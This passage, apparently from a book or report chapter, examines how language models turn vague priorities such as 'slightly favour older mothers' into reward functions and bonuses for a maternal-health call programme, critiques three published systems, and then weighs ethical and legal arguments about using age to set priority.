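| Step-by-step reasoning, then solver code | 9 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| ASTOR | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Agents that write and repair code | 8 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Several expert agents | 7 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Language model without a solver | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

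When the weights were shown, every valid roster was the best possible one. The only failures were rosters that broke a scheduling rule and runs that produced no usable roster. When the weights were hidden, the methods that used a solver often missed the best roster, but their valid rosters were only 1 to 6 points worse. One point is the penalty for refusing a single slight request.

They may be small because the published weights are easy to guess. Someone who had to put numbers on "slightly prefers", "prefers" and "strongly prefers" might well write 1, 2 and 3. The same phrases would describe 1, 5 and 9 just as well, and if the collection had used those weights, a method that guessed 1, 2 and 3 could have lost many more points. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that 3, 14, 86 and 1592 would give the same order as 1, 2, 3 and 100. The test therefore measures agreement with one of the many sets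 of weights that fit the words, and a method that chose another defensible set would lose points.

The nurse problems presented all three phrases together, so the language model could compare them, whereas Tabach's model saw one word per session. This may partly explain why the finer distinctions disappeared in his experiment. Similarly, the earlier studies of people found that the choice of intensifier often made little difference when each group saw a different one. A modeller who wants "slightly" to differ from "somewhat" could ask for both numbers in the same request, although neither study tested this, and the numbers would still be only the model's guesses. If the planner can name a share, such as 55 percent, the modeller would do better to put that in the request, since even the small model that confused "slightly" with "somewhat" reproduced exact percentages without error.

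## Reward functions written and revised by language models

A language model can also test and revise a weight it has proposed. A solver runs with the weight, a simulation shows who would get calls, and the model then revises the weight. Milind Tambe and his co-authors have built three such systems for programmes like ARMMAN's. In the first, the language model replaces the solver's whole objective. In the second, it writes candidate objectives and a fixed rule chooses among them. In the third, it may only add bonuses to task utility.

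### How the solver ranks patients over many weeks

All three systems use the same restless-bandit model as SAHELI, in which women's states change from week to week. Even if each of 800 women is simply engaged or disengaged, there are 2⁸⁰⁰ combinations of states, so Verma and colleagues also rank women by Whittle's notional payments.

In the one-round example this payment was just the gain from a call. Over a long programme it also reflects how long the effect lasts. For a disengaged older patient with more schooling and a high income, the odds that Xiong and Tambe published give the following:

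1. A call raises her chance of being engaged next week by 0.55.
2. If she is engaged, she has a 0.5 chance of still being engaged a week later without another call. If she isn't, she has a 0.1 chance of coming back unprompted. The difference, 0.4, is the part of the effect that lasts into a second week. A further 0.4 of that lasts into a third, and so on.
3. Bringing her back is therefore worth 0.6 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 0.6 / (1 − 0.4) = 1.0.
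4. The payment is 0.55 × 1.0 = 0.55.

For an otherwise identical patient with a low income, a call also adds 0.55 to the chance that she comes back, but only 0.2 of the effect lasts into each further week. Bringing her back is therefore worth 0.75, and the payment is 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.41. With only one round to plan for, a call to either patient was worth 0.33.

This would explain a result in the full simulation, where the default allocation gives 78 percent of calls to high-income mothers and 22 percent to low-income mothers. The reward function does not include income, but the solver allocates more calls to high-income mothers because their engagement lasts longer.

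### The Decision-Language Model

Behari and colleagues built the earliest of the three systems, the Decision-Language Model, in 2024. A user types a request, and the system then goes through these steps:

1. A program combines the request with coding instructions and a list of 43 features, such as age band, language and preferred time for calls.
2. The language model, an early version of Google's Gemini Pro, writes two candidate reward functions, each a single line of code.
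3. For each function, another program trains a policy for choosing whom to call, using simulated women based on ARMMAN's records.
4. The program simulates each policy and reports what percentage of all engagement came from each age band, income band and so on.
5. The language model picks the function whose percentages best fit the request. That function goes into the next prompt as an example, and the cycle runs once more.

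The 16 requests in the researchers' tests all contain "slightly" or "slight". One is "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution." To score the results, they wrote their own reward function for each request. An engaged woman counts for 0.1, plus 2 if she belongs to the named group, so an engaged woman in the oldest group counts 21 times as much as any other engaged woman.

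A policy scores 0 if it does no better on this function than random calls, and 1 if it does as well as a policy trained directly on the function. ARMMAN's default averaged 0.57 over the 16 requests. The language model's functions averaged 0.85 at the first attempt and 0.92 after revision (the paper's main text gives 0.87 and 0.93). Behari and colleagues consider this close to human-level performance.

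The scores do show that a short request can redirect the calls. They are poor evidence that the system understood "slightly", because few planners would use that word for a weight of 21 to 1. The paper prints two of the functions that the language model wrote for the request about the oldest women. If we apply the same relative values to older patients in the running example, where a multiplier has no effect until it passes 1.625, we get very different allocations:

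| Reward function | Value of an engaged older patient relative to a younger one | Calls to older patients |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' scoring function | 21 | 400 |
| Language model, first attempt | 1.67 | 400 |
| Language model, after revision | 1.2 | 200 |

The revised function comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "slightly", but here it leaves the default unchanged. A planner who wanted only a small change would have reason to worry about a high score, because the score rewards calls that suit the 21-to-1 goal.

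The prompt also gave the language model example weights. Its sample answer to a different request used 0.1 and 2, the same weights as in the scoring functions. The paper prints a function for women who may be hard to reach by phone, which also uses those two weights. Behari and colleagues also noticed that the language model often searched for weights in factors of ten. That is too coarse for a slight priority. Added to a base value of 1, weights of 0.1 and 1 give multipliers of 1.1 and 2, with nothing in between.

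A reward function can score highly without most of the relevant features. For a request to favour women without their own phone, the revised functions contained on average only 17 percent of the relevant features, yet the score was 0.97. Behari and colleagues suggest that other features can substitute for the relevant ones if they are correlated with them. Such a substitute may stop working when the programme moves to a region where the correlation is different.

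Another weakness is that the reports in step 4 give each group's percentage of engagement but not the total. In the running example, giving older patients every call raises their share of the benefit from 46 to 100 percent. A language model given only those percentages could not detect that the total benefit had fallen from 144 to 114. The system also has no separate term for task utility, so "while still prioritizing all" has an effect only if the language model writes such a term into the function.

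### The Social Choice Language Model

Verma and colleagues found that when a request named two groups, the Decision-Language Model often chose a poor reward function from its own candidates, sometimes when another candidate was better for both groups. They tested 12 such requests on simulated populations of 2,100 women, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. On average, engagement in the group that fared worse was 5.3 percent lower than under the default, even though the requests were meant to help both groups.

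Their Social Choice Language Model leaves the writing to the language model but takes the final choice away from it:

1. The language model writes four candidate functions in each of five rounds, and the system keeps all 20.
2. For each clause of the request, such as "prioritise older women", the system obtains a separate reward function that represents that clause alone. It simulates every candidate and scores it by the percentage change in this reward from the default.
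3. The user picks a welfare rule, which combines the scores and selects a candidate.

The rules are the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian ones described earlier for two managers who disagree. With the utilitarian rule, which picks the highest total score, the group that fared worse gained 2.2 percent on average instead of losing 5.3 percent. The egalitarian rule did not help that group more, although it maximises the lowest score. The group gained 2.1 percent, and the two groups' combined gain fell from 21.5 to 11.5 percent. The scores in step 2 are only estimates of what a clause means, and the final evaluation used a different measure. A user who picks the egalitarian rule may therefore give up much of the combined gain without better protecting the group that fares worse.

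The simulator's scores were important to the improvement. In another version, a language model rated each candidate from 1 to 5 on each clause. With those ratings and the utilitarian rule, the group that fared worse lost 6.5 percent, slightly more than under the earlier system.

### Side effects on groups that nobody named

In one of Verma and colleagues' examples, the Decision-Language Model received a request to prioritise women with low incomes. Their engagement rose, but engagement among highly educated women fell. The request hadn't mentioned education, and a user who checked only the income figures would have missed this drop.

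Users of the newer system can add a clause for each unnamed feature, such as "do not change the distribution for education". The system scores this clause with the earth mover's distance, which measures how much engagement would have to move between bands, and how far, to restore the default pattern. Moving engagement across two bands counts twice as much as moving the same amount across one. Users can also add a clause to maximise total engagement.

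The table gives the average results for 18 requests, six that name one group and 12 that name two. DLM is the Decision-Language Model, and SCLM is the Social Choice Language Model, used here with simulator scores and the utilitarian rule. For requests that name two groups, the first column of figures shows the sum of their changes.

| Version | Change for named groups | Unintended shift | Change in total engagement |
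|---|---|---|---|
| DLM, priorities only | +6.8% | 0.302 | −6.2% |
| DLM, also told to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.276 | Not given |
| DLM, also told to maximise the total | +3.4% | Not given | −5.7% |
| SCLM, priorities only | +13.1% | 0.316 | −5.4% |
| SCLM, with clauses against shifts | +15.4% | 0.099 | Not given |
| SCLM, with a clause for the total | +8.9% | Not given | −3.9% |
| SCLM, with both kinds of clause | +11.5% | Not given | −3.9% |

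Separating the choice of reward function from the writing did not by itself reduce side effects, as the shift was 0.316 with the newer system and 0.302 with the older one. Scoring the shifts cut them by more than two-thirds. Using the older system's prompt to ask for smaller shifts hardly reduced them and wiped out the gain for the named groups. A modeller who cares about a side effect should therefore measure it and include it in the selection rule, because a sentence in the prompt may barely reduce it.

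The gain unexpectedly rose from 13.1 to 15.4 percent when the system also had to avoid shifts. If the scores were perfect and the candidates the same, an extra criterion could not increase the gain, because the first version would already have picked the candidate with the largest gain. The difference is small enough to be chance, or the first version may have missed better candidates because its scores were inaccurate.

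Verma and colleagues prove a limit on the loss from inaccurate scores. If every score is between α and 1/α times its true value, the chosen reward function achieves at least α² times the best possible combined score. With α = 0.9, the loss is at most 19 percent. The guarantee applies only to positive scores, but a percentage change can be negative. Under the Nash rule, two decreases of 10 percent would have the same product as two increases of 10 percent, so an implementation has to rescale such scores first.

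Rescaling can change how much influence a clause has. For the clauses on shifts and total engagement, the system gives the best candidate a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. Suppose three candidates have shifts of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, so their scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. If the language model adds a fourth candidate with a shift of 1.10, the first three score 1, 0.9 and 0.8. The differences among them are now a fifth as large, so the clause has much less influence on the choice among them, even though the planner's priorities are the same and nobody would choose the fourth candidate.

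The system also has no way to represent a slight priority. The test requests use the word "prioritize" without specifying a degree, and the utilitarian rule picks the candidate with the highest combined score, however large the resulting change. Verma and colleagues mention that a user could attach an importance weight to each clause. That would allow a weaker priority, but the planner would then have to supply the kind of number she hoped to avoid.

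### VORTEX

Xiong and Tambe designed VORTEX to protect the task utility that an organisation may have spent years calibrating. The language model can only add a bonus or deduction for calling particular kinds of patient, and can't rewrite the objective itself.

The theory begins with the mix of people served. Let D(z) be the fraction of all calls that go to group z, and D*(z) the fraction that the planner would prefer. The distance between the two mixes is an f-divergence,

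C = sum over groups of D*(z) × f(D(z) / D*(z)),

where f is a convex function that equals 0 when the two fractions match. One common choice is f(t) = t ln t. If half the calls go to older patients and the planner would prefer 55 percent, the distance is then 0.005. Xiong and Tambe combine this distance with task utility U in a weighted sum, λU − (1 − λ)C, with λ between 0 and 1.

To turn the distance into a bonus that existing solvers can use, they approximate it by a straight line around the current mix:

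1. A small change in group z's share changes the distance by about f′(D(z)/D*(z)) times that change, where f′ is the slope of f.
2. With B calls a round for T rounds, one more call to group z raises its share by 1/(BT).
3. The call therefore changes the weighted sum by about −(1 − λ) × f′(D(z)/D*(z)) / (BT), in addition to its effect on task utility.
4. Dividing everything by λ gives task utility its original scale again.

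The result is a fixed bonus for each call to group z:

bonus(z) = −((1 − λ) / (λBT)) × f′(D(z) / D*(z)).

A group with too small a share gets a larger bonus than one with too large a share. (The paper's main text leaves out the minus sign, but the derivation in its appendix includes it. Without it, the bonus would favour groups that already have too many calls.)

In the running example, with 400 calls in one round and a target of 55 percent, equal weights (λ = 0.5) make a call to an older patient worth only 0.0005 more than a call to a younger one. Calls start to move when this difference reaches 0.15, which would require lowering λ to about 0.003. A planner would be unlikely to guess that value, which supports Xiong and Tambe's view that nobody should have to choose λ by hand. The straight-line approximation is also accurate only for small changes, and a fixed bonus can make the allocation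 jump well past the target.

VORTEX doesn't calculate this formula. Instead, it looks for suitable bonuses through repeated feedback:

1. The language model receives a prompt with a fixed description of the task and a section that changes from round to round. It returns six numbers, for high and low income, high and low education, and high and low age. A mother's bonus is the sum of the three that apply to her.
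2. The existing solver adds the bonuses to its usual rewards and chooses whom to call.
3. A program compares task utility and each group's share of calls with the previous round, then describes the changes in words. In the paper's illustration, utility falls from 82.4 to 80.7, coverage rises from 22.0 to 27.5 percent, and the feedback recommends a larger bonus for patients under 25.
4. The program adds this feedback to the changing section of the prompt, and the next round begins.

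Xiong and Tambe call the feedback a "text gradient", by analogy with the numerical gradients that determine which way ordinary learning programs adjust their settings.

The method was tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the simulated population of 800 mothers, with 400 calls a week and 50 runs of each experiment. The six preferences each favoured one group of mothers, defined by high or low income, high or low education, or older or younger age. Calls shifted towards the favoured group every time, but every preference lowered task utility below the default's median of about 432. In a second simulation, a wildlife agency chose 100 of 400 areas to patrol each week, and the preferences concerned animal density and ease of access.

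Over five rounds of feedback, task utility under VORTEX fell slightly and then held steady, while the favoured group's share rose. Under the older Decision-Language Model, both figures swung widely, and coverage of low-income mothers reached a high peak in the same round that utility collapsed. This is a fair argument for keeping task utility in the objective, though the result is unsurprising because the Decision-Language Model was never designed to preserve utility.

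VORTEX also lets an organisation keep the solver it already trusts, and a modeller can check six numbers more easily than a newly written line of code. Small bonuses limit the loss of task utility. If the largest difference between two patients' bonuses is 0.03, an optimal solver loses at most 0.03 units of task utility, on average, for each call it moves.

None of the three papers reports a trial with real calls. Behari and colleagues write that any real use would first need comprehensive field tests and ethical approval. They also write that they tested only English requests, although the programme serves speakers of several Indian languages.

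### What became of "slightly"

Xiong and Tambe write that the preference in their simulation is to "slightly prefer" mothers with certain features, but the public health prompt they print does not contain the word "slightly". In it, they instruct the language model to raise the favoured group's share above the baseline and towards 50 percent, to give that group a positive bonus, and to keep the numbers small, for example between −0.02 and +0.02. The researchers had already turned "slightly" into a target and a typical bonus size before the language model started.

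The same target calls for very different changes, depending on where a group starts:

| Favoured group | Share of calls by default | Change needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Older mothers | 47.6% | 2.4 points up |
| Younger mothers | 52.4% | 2.4 points down |
| Low-income mothers | 22% | 28 points up |
| High-income mothers | 78% | 28 points down |

The target for older mothers is a reasonable reading of "slightly", but the target for low-income mothers more than doubles their share. The instructions for younger and high-income mothers contradict each other, because a share cannot rise above its baseline and also move towards a target below it.

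With the preference for low incomes, the share of calls to low-income mothers rose from 22 to 75 percent, 25 points above the target. A shift this large might be a good policy in a programme for poor women, but it is more than a slight preference. The paper prints a log only for the preference for older mothers, so readers can't check which bonuses produced this result.

The log for older mothers shows a much smaller change:

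| Run | Bonus for older mothers | Bonus for younger mothers | Older share | Task utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | None | 47.6% | 8,574.0 |
| First round | +0.02 | −0.01 | 53.3% | 8,511.0 |
| Second round | +0.02 | −0.01 | 54.0% | 8,496.8 |

Raising the share by about six points while reducing task utility by less than 1 percent is close to what the planner in the original example wanted. But the language model contributed little to the size of the change, because it returned the largest bonus in the range the prompt suggested and then repeated the same numbers.

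The feedback after the first round reported that older mothers' share had passed the 50 percent target, yet it recommended a larger bonus for them "to reach 50% coverage". The feedback after the second round repeated the recommendation. Following this advice would have moved the allocation further from the target. The language model instead repeated its earlier bonuses, which kept the share near 54 percent.

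The formula behind VORTEX would have done the opposite. With f(t) = t ln t and a target of 50 percent, λ can be set to give older mothers the 0.03 advantage they had in the first round. With the same λ and an older share of 53.3 percent, the formula gives them a disadvantage of about 0.04. The formula therefore pushes the share back towards the target, while the feedback in the log pushes it up even after it has passed the target.

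The bonuses were the same in the second round, so only random variation in the simulation can explain why the older share rose by another 0.7 points and utility fell by 14.2. The system reported these differences to the language model in the same way as the effects of a real adjustment. A modeller could avoid this by averaging many simulated runs before each comparison, or by using the same random draws in both rounds.

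### What the guarantee covers

Xiong and Tambe prove that VORTEX converges to a Pareto-optimal allocation if the solver finds the best plan for any set of bonuses, the distance from the preferred mix is convex, and the feedback points, on average, almost exactly in the direction that improves the weighted sum.

The first assumption is doubtful for restless bandits because Whittle's shortcut does not always find the best plan. The logged loss is also higher than the assumption allows. An optimal solver would lose at most 0.03 units of task utility for each call it moved to an older mother. A rise of 5.7 percentage points moves 1,140 of the 20,000 calls made over 50 weeks, at 400 a week, so the loss should be at most about 34 units. The logged loss was 63. The excess may be due to chance, but a suboptimal solver could also cause it.

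Convexity is a reasonable assumption about the distance, and standard measures satisfy it. Even with this assumption, the separate "if and only if" theorem on weighted sums is false, because the three rota plans are a counterexample.

Xiong and Tambe call the assumption about feedback the most critical. They argue that a structured comparison of two runs makes it plausible, but in the log the advice pointed the wrong way once the share had passed the target. Their proof also relies on adjustments that shrink on a schedule, and nothing in the printed prompt makes the language model follow one.

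The conclusion can fail even with an optimal solver, a convex distance and perfect feedback. The proof shows that the bonuses settle at a stationary point, where a very small adjustment would not change the weighted sum. Suppose the planner in the running example wants 55 percent of calls to go to older patients. If the bonus for older patients is 0.20, they get all 400 calls, and changing it to 0.19 or 0.21 moves none, so 0.20 is a stationary point. But the resulting allocation is worth only 114 units and misses the target by 45 percentage points. The default is worth 144 units and misses it by 5, so the process can stop at an allocation that is worse than the default on both goals.

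The proof doesn't account for this because it assumes that the weighted sum changes smoothly with the bonuses. It also wrongly treats the number of calls a group receives as the rate at which task utility changes with that group's bonus. That is the rate for the solver's total including the bonuses, but task utility alone can't rise above the default's, whatever the bonus.

Even a corrected proof would not show that the planner gets what she meant. The theorem assumes that the language model's interpretation of her request corresponds to some weight λ, and guarantees an allocation that is Pareto-optimal for that weight. If the language model interprets "slightly" as a strong preference, the guarantee applies to the strong preference. The running example has 201 Pareto-optimal allocations, and the theorem doesn't identify which one she meant, so she still has to judge the result herself.

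### Training on uncertain judgements

A different approach is to train the language model on people's judgements about which reward function fits a request. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) start from a common method that trains a model on pairs of answers, each labelled with the answer judges preferred. This method can make the model overconfident when the judgements are noisy. The researchers argue that collecting more data won't fix this, because people disagree with one another and change their own answers over time.

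Their version allows for error in the recorded preferences. If a fraction q of judges preferred the first answer, the training considers fractions as far away as

q ± √(ρ × q × (1 − q)),

where ρ sets how much error to allow for, and uses whichever end counts most against the model's current view. Suppose that ten people compare two reward functions for "slightly" and ρ is 0.04. If they split evenly, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If nine of them agree, it runs only from 0.84 to 0.96. The model therefore loses more for being confident about a pair on which people are divided.

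Kim and colleagues tested the method on a standard set of general comparisons and on designing reward functions for a public health programme. They report that it handled noisy judgements better than existing versions. The method allows for error only when q is a fraction between 0 and 1. A single yes or no makes q either 1 or 0, so the training is the same as the ordinary kind unless the modeller adds some uncertainty by hand. To benefit from the method with only one planner, the modeller would have to put the same comparison to her several times and record how often her answer changed.

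## Who may set the priority, and objections to setting it as a number

A planner can type an instruction and have a new call list the same afternoon, without anyone asking whether older patients should have priority or whether she has the right to decide that. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about whether age should count, and those who wanted it to count have mostly favoured the young.

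### The case for favouring the young

The best-known argument borrows a phrase from cricket. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, explores the feeling that everyone deserves a "fair innings", and the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone is entitled to a normal span of healthy life, traditionally 70 years.
2. Somebody who dies sooner has missed part of what she was due, while somebody who lives longer is on borrowed time.
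3. Fairness concerns a person's whole life, not how ill she is today.
4. A year of life therefore counts for more if it goes to somebody who would otherwise fall short of the normal span.

Maximising years of life already tends to favour younger patients in emergencies, because they have more years to gain. Williams (2001), in *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse*, notes that the fair innings argument might justify giving older patients even lower priority.

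Critics have questioned how anyone can set the normal span. *The fair innings argument and increasing life spans* rejects life expectancy at birth as the measure. One difficulty is that life expectancy changes, so an age that counts as a full innings in one decade can fall short in the next. Hazra and colleagues (2018), writing when 125 million people were 80 or older, return to Williams's argument and dispute the idea that longer lives unfairly burden younger generations.

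### The case for ignoring age

The philosopher John Harris had already discussed a fair innings argument twelve years before Williams's paper. Harris (1985), in *The Value of Life*, weighs it against an argument that age should not count at all:

1. Everyone who wants to go on living values the rest of her life, and normally nobody knows how long that will be.
2. Letting somebody die when others could save her is wrong because it frustrates this wish.
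3. The wish can be as strong at 70 as at 17.
4. People who hold it equally strongly therefore suffer the same injustice if they lose their lives, whatever their age or life expectancy.

Harris imagines a fire in a lecture theatre full of students aged 17 to 55 and asks whether the rescuers should shout "youngest first!" He also describes a man with cancer who has six months to live and is then in an accident. If the rescuers pass him over because of his cancer, the illness has led to a second misfortune.

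When two people differ only in age, this argument supports drawing lots. A phone programme could go further and draw lots among all 800 patients in the running example, ignoring how much a call would help each of them. On average this would split the calls evenly among the four groups, as proportional fairness does, and lose the same 18 units of benefit.

Harris also thinks the fair innings threshold is unstable. Suppose a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old need the same dialysis place. Both are under the threshold of 70, so under the fair innings argument the hospital should toss a coin. But the 30-year-old can object that 40 years already seems like a good innings to her. If we accept her objection, we must also accept a 20-year-old's objection against her, and the threshold falls towards zero.

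Harris considers the reply that if most people need seven minutes to run a mile, a runner who gets four minutes has no fairer a chance of finishing than one who gets three. In the same way, 40 years may be no closer to a full life than 30. Harris thinks this reply has some force, but people value the distance they cover as well as reaching the end.

In the end he accepts a limited version of fair innings and leaves "old" vague. A hospital may prefer the younger of two patients if all reasonable people would agree that only the older one is nearing old age. If they would disagree, it should choose arbitrarily. This is close to Fine's test, which checks every acceptable reading of a vague word.

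Harris's rule is hard to program because it cannot be expressed as a fixed bonus for each age. Suppose 45 is clearly not old, 76 clearly is, and 60 is in doubt. The 45-year-old then has priority over the 76-year-old, but the 60-year-old ties with both. With fixed bonuses, two people who each tie with a third must have equal scores, so the 45-year-old could not have priority over the 76-year-old. The solver would need a rule for comparing pairs of patients instead.

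The fair innings argument and Harris's argument both concern who lives and who dies. Almost every mother in a programme like ARMMAN's is far younger than 70, and a missed phone call rarely determines whether she reaches that age. The planner therefore has little reason to favour younger mothers under the fair innings argument, and Harris's argument does not support favouring older ones.

### Reasons for favouring older patients

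The planner might point to medical risk, since high blood pressure and diabetes in pregnancy become more common as mothers get older. This justifies a priority only if calls reduce the harm and the solver's measure of engagement doesn't reflect the difference. If both hold, the planner has found a fault in the task utility. In the running example, if bringing back an older patient prevented twice as much illness as bringing back a younger one, calls to older patients with less schooling would deserve to come first because they did more good. The modeller should then correct the measure of benefit, using medical evidence to decide the size of the correction.

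The argument from risk may also justify giving priority to different patients. Pregnancy is dangerous for young teenagers too, so a priority that rises steadily with age would miss some of the mothers most at risk.

Barriers to access are a different reason for setting a priority. An older patient may share a phone, hear badly or live far from a clinic, so a call may achieve less for her. The solver then ranks her lower because the service is hard for her to use. This resembles Harris's complaint about the man with cancer, though far less is at stake. A planner who sets the priority for this reason is accepting a smaller total benefit to give patients who face a barrier a better chance, rather than correcting a measurement.

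### Recording the reason with the number

A priority for age and a priority for need can produce identical call lists for years. Suppose the planner wants to help women who live far from a clinic, and today all 400 older patients live far away and all 400 younger ones live nearby. Giving at least 55 percent of calls to older patients would then move the same 20 calls as giving at least 55 percent to distant patients.

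Now suppose that a clinic opens near the older patients with less schooling, and another closes near the younger patients with less schooling. The two rules now differ:

| Rule | Who gains the 20 calls | Loss of benefit | Older share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 55% to older patients | Older patients with less schooling, now near a clinic | 3 units | 55% |
| At least 55% to distant patients | Younger patients with less schooling, now far from one | 1.8 units | 50% |

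If the file contains only "older share: 55 percent", a later manager can't tell that the rule has stopped serving its purpose. She can't assume that it has, because her predecessor may have wanted to favour older women for their age alone. The modeller should therefore store the reason next to the number, and the facts that would make it out of date. If the records include each woman's distance from a clinic, using distance directly would be better still.

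### Whether a number is too precise

One objection to any figure is that it looks more exact than the judgement behind it. A planner who says "slightly" hasn't judged that 55 percent is right and 56 percent is wrong. People also often change their answers to close cases when researchers ask them again.

Williams replies that officials who answer to the public can't just list the principles they considered, because without weights the same list could justify almost any decision. Citizens are entitled to know what weight each principle received, so that they can see which one was decisive.

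Like a limit, a choice made without a number implies a weight. Suppose the planner rejects all formulas and moves 20 calls by hand, giving up one engaged patient for every four calls moved. The next month only 300 calls are available, and she refuses to move any, although moving ten would now lose only one engaged patient. No constant weight fits both decisions. She may have a good reason for the difference, but nobody would think to ask for it unless she had worked out the two rates. Williams suggests that public bodies use published weights to test their own consistency.

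This reply shows that her decisions imply rates of exchange, but not that she had a weight in mind. Williams himself points out that the rate at which people would trade one good for another depends on how much of each they already have. A planner could reasonably publish a range of 53 to 57 percent, say which figure the solver uses, and explain that she picked it for convenience.

Some people also find it inhumane to reduce patients to numbers. Williams thinks this objection misunderstands compassion, because the statistics represent real people with names and worried families. He asks for "statistical compassion" towards people we can't identify. His argument is somewhat persuasive for a phone programme, because the younger patients who lose calls are just as real as the older ones who gain them, and nobody will learn which of them would have come back.

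### Trades that some moral views forbid

When a solver adds up benefits, many small ones can outweigh a large one. Harris compares a drug that gives 121,000 people one more month of life with another that gives 1,000 people ten more years. The first adds 121,000 months and the second 120,000, so a solver that maximised months of life would choose the first. Many people would find that choice wrong, and some would say that no number of extra months could justify it.

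The same can happen in a phone programme. Suppose one patient reports a dangerous symptom and needs a home visit, which takes as much staff time as 20 calls. To fit in the visit, the solver would have to drop the 20 calls that achieve least, at a loss of 6.6 units, or 11 engaged patients. If the modeller has given the visit a value of 5, the patient doesn't get it. A larger value would solve the problem in this case, but somebody who thinks the patient has a right to the visit will object to comparing it with the calls at all.

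The modeller can use a strict ordering instead, so that the staff visit everyone with a dangerous symptom before making any other calls. This fits the moral view, but it puts no limit on how much benefit from calls can be lost. Twenty such patients would use up all the staff time, and all 144 units of that benefit would be lost. The staff would have to make the last visit even if it did almost nothing.

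When outcomes are uncertain, a rule without weights still needs a number, because someone must decide how high a patient's risk has to be for the rule to apply. Suppose that two patients have at least a 10 percent chance of a serious complication, and 15 have at least a 1 percent chance. A rule with a 10 percent threshold takes up the time of 40 calls, while one with a 1 percent threshold takes up the time of 300. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore deciding how many calls to give up for how much safety. A planner may still choose such a rule because she wants staff and patients to be certain that nobody will trade away an urgent visit, but she should first work out how many calls would be lost.

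### Choices hidden from the people affected

A bonus in a solver's code can shift calls from some patients to others for years without any patient knowing it exists. The younger women who lose calls aren't told they were refused, because they never applied. They may have strong views about using age to set priority, but they have no occasion to express them.

In the late 1990s, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a procedure for limiting health care when people disagree about principles. They called it accountability for reasonableness, and it has four conditions. In a phone programme they might work as follows:

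- Publicity: the programme publishes the older share it aims for, the expected loss of engagement and the reasons for accepting it.
- Relevance: the reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to sharing out health care. "Older mothers face more complications" could qualify, but "the donor prefers them" would not.
- Revision and appeal: people can challenge the rule, and the programme changes it when new evidence or arguments warrant that.
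- Enforcement: somebody with the power to do so checks that the programme meets the other three conditions.

Appeals are the hardest part here, because a woman who doesn't know she missed out on a call can't complain about it. Health workers or women's groups would have to appeal on behalf of everyone affected, and they would need call figures broken down by age, schooling and income. Publication alone may not help much, since Boston's walk-zone reserve was public policy for years before researchers showed that it had almost no effect.

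The conditions also don't determine the number. Fair-minded people can agree that medical risk is relevant and still disagree about whether it justifies five points or twenty. And somebody has to judge which reasons are relevant. Williams discusses a related proposal, in which voters would hear from neutral experts and then have to justify their choices in acceptable ethical terms, and asks who would decide what is acceptable.

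### Taking the weight from the public

Williams would rather get the weight from the public directly. He imagines two equally large groups, with life expectancies of 78 and 73 years, and asks people to choose between two policies. Policy A gives everyone two more years, and policy B gives four more years to the worse-off group only. The interviewer then reduces the years policy B adds, step by step, until the person switches to A.

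The switching point reveals a weight. Let a year for the worse-off group count w times as much as a year for the better-off one, and let B give the worse-off group g years. Somebody who finds the policies equally good has

2 + 2w = gw, so w = 2 / (g − 2).

A person who switches at three years gives the worse-off group a weight of 2, and one who switches at two and a half years gives it a weight of 4. Somebody who still prefers B when g is 2 has no finite weight. She would deny the better-off group two years, with no gain to the worse-off group, just to narrow the gap from five years to three.

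Williams suggests using the weight of the median person, who would be on the winning side of any majority vote. He also suggests repeating the questions with groups that differ by occupation, sex, region or generation, because people may care about some gaps more than others.

He writes that a person who dislikes the majority's principles can try to persuade others, and until she succeeds must put up with those principles or move. This answer is weak for people at the bottom of a priority list. Participants in Freedman and colleagues' kidney study strongly favoured younger patients, and older patients could hardly protect themselves by moving. Courts and legislatures limit what majorities may do to such groups, so a survey can inform the size of a priority without giving anybody the authority to impose it.

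### How far a manager's authority goes

ARMMAN's staff already decide every week whom to call. A woman they miss this week may get a call next week, and no law entitles her to one. A manager could reasonably move a few calls on her own authority if the organisation had set limits in advance. Its board might allow any change that reduces the benefit by less than 1 percent and lasts no more than a month, as long as the manager records her reason. In the running example, she could then move nine calls. The modeller should build these limits into the solver as hard constraints, because an instruction in a language model's prompt may have little effect.

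She needs to consult others if she wants to use a new personal characteristic, make a lasting change or withdraw something that patients rely on. These should include the younger patients who would lose calls, some of whom are poor and have just as much trouble reaching a clinic.

Even a hospital may lack the authority to set priorities alone when survival is at stake. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2021 that the legislature had to protect people with disabilities if intensive care ran short, so parliament added section 5c to the Infection Protection Act in December 2022. Under its rules, as described in the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival. They could not use age, disability or frailty as criteria, and normally two experienced doctors had to agree on each decision.

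The section also forbade doctors to take treatment away from one patient to give it to another. This was a hard constraint, so if a patient with a 20 percent chance of survival had the last ventilator and one with an 80 percent chance arrived, the doctors could not switch it, even though switching might save more lives. The rule also meant that no patient already on a ventilator had to fear losing it to somebody with better prospects.

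Doctors challenged the section, and in an order published on 4 November 2025 the court declared it void. It found that the rules restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession, and that the federal parliament had no power to make them. Two of the eight judges dissented. The court did not decide whether a ban on using age was acceptable in itself. Its 2021 ruling still requires the legislature to protect disabled patients. The states may pass similar rules.

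The Ärztekammer Bremen, a regional doctors' chamber, welcomed the decision in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025). In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree on uniform rules without delay. Otherwise, a patient's protection could depend on where she falls ill.

### Age in British and American law

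British and American law both allow some uses of age in allocating services but require a justification. These laws would not normally govern an Indian charity's phone calls, but a similar programme in Britain or the United States would have to take them into account.

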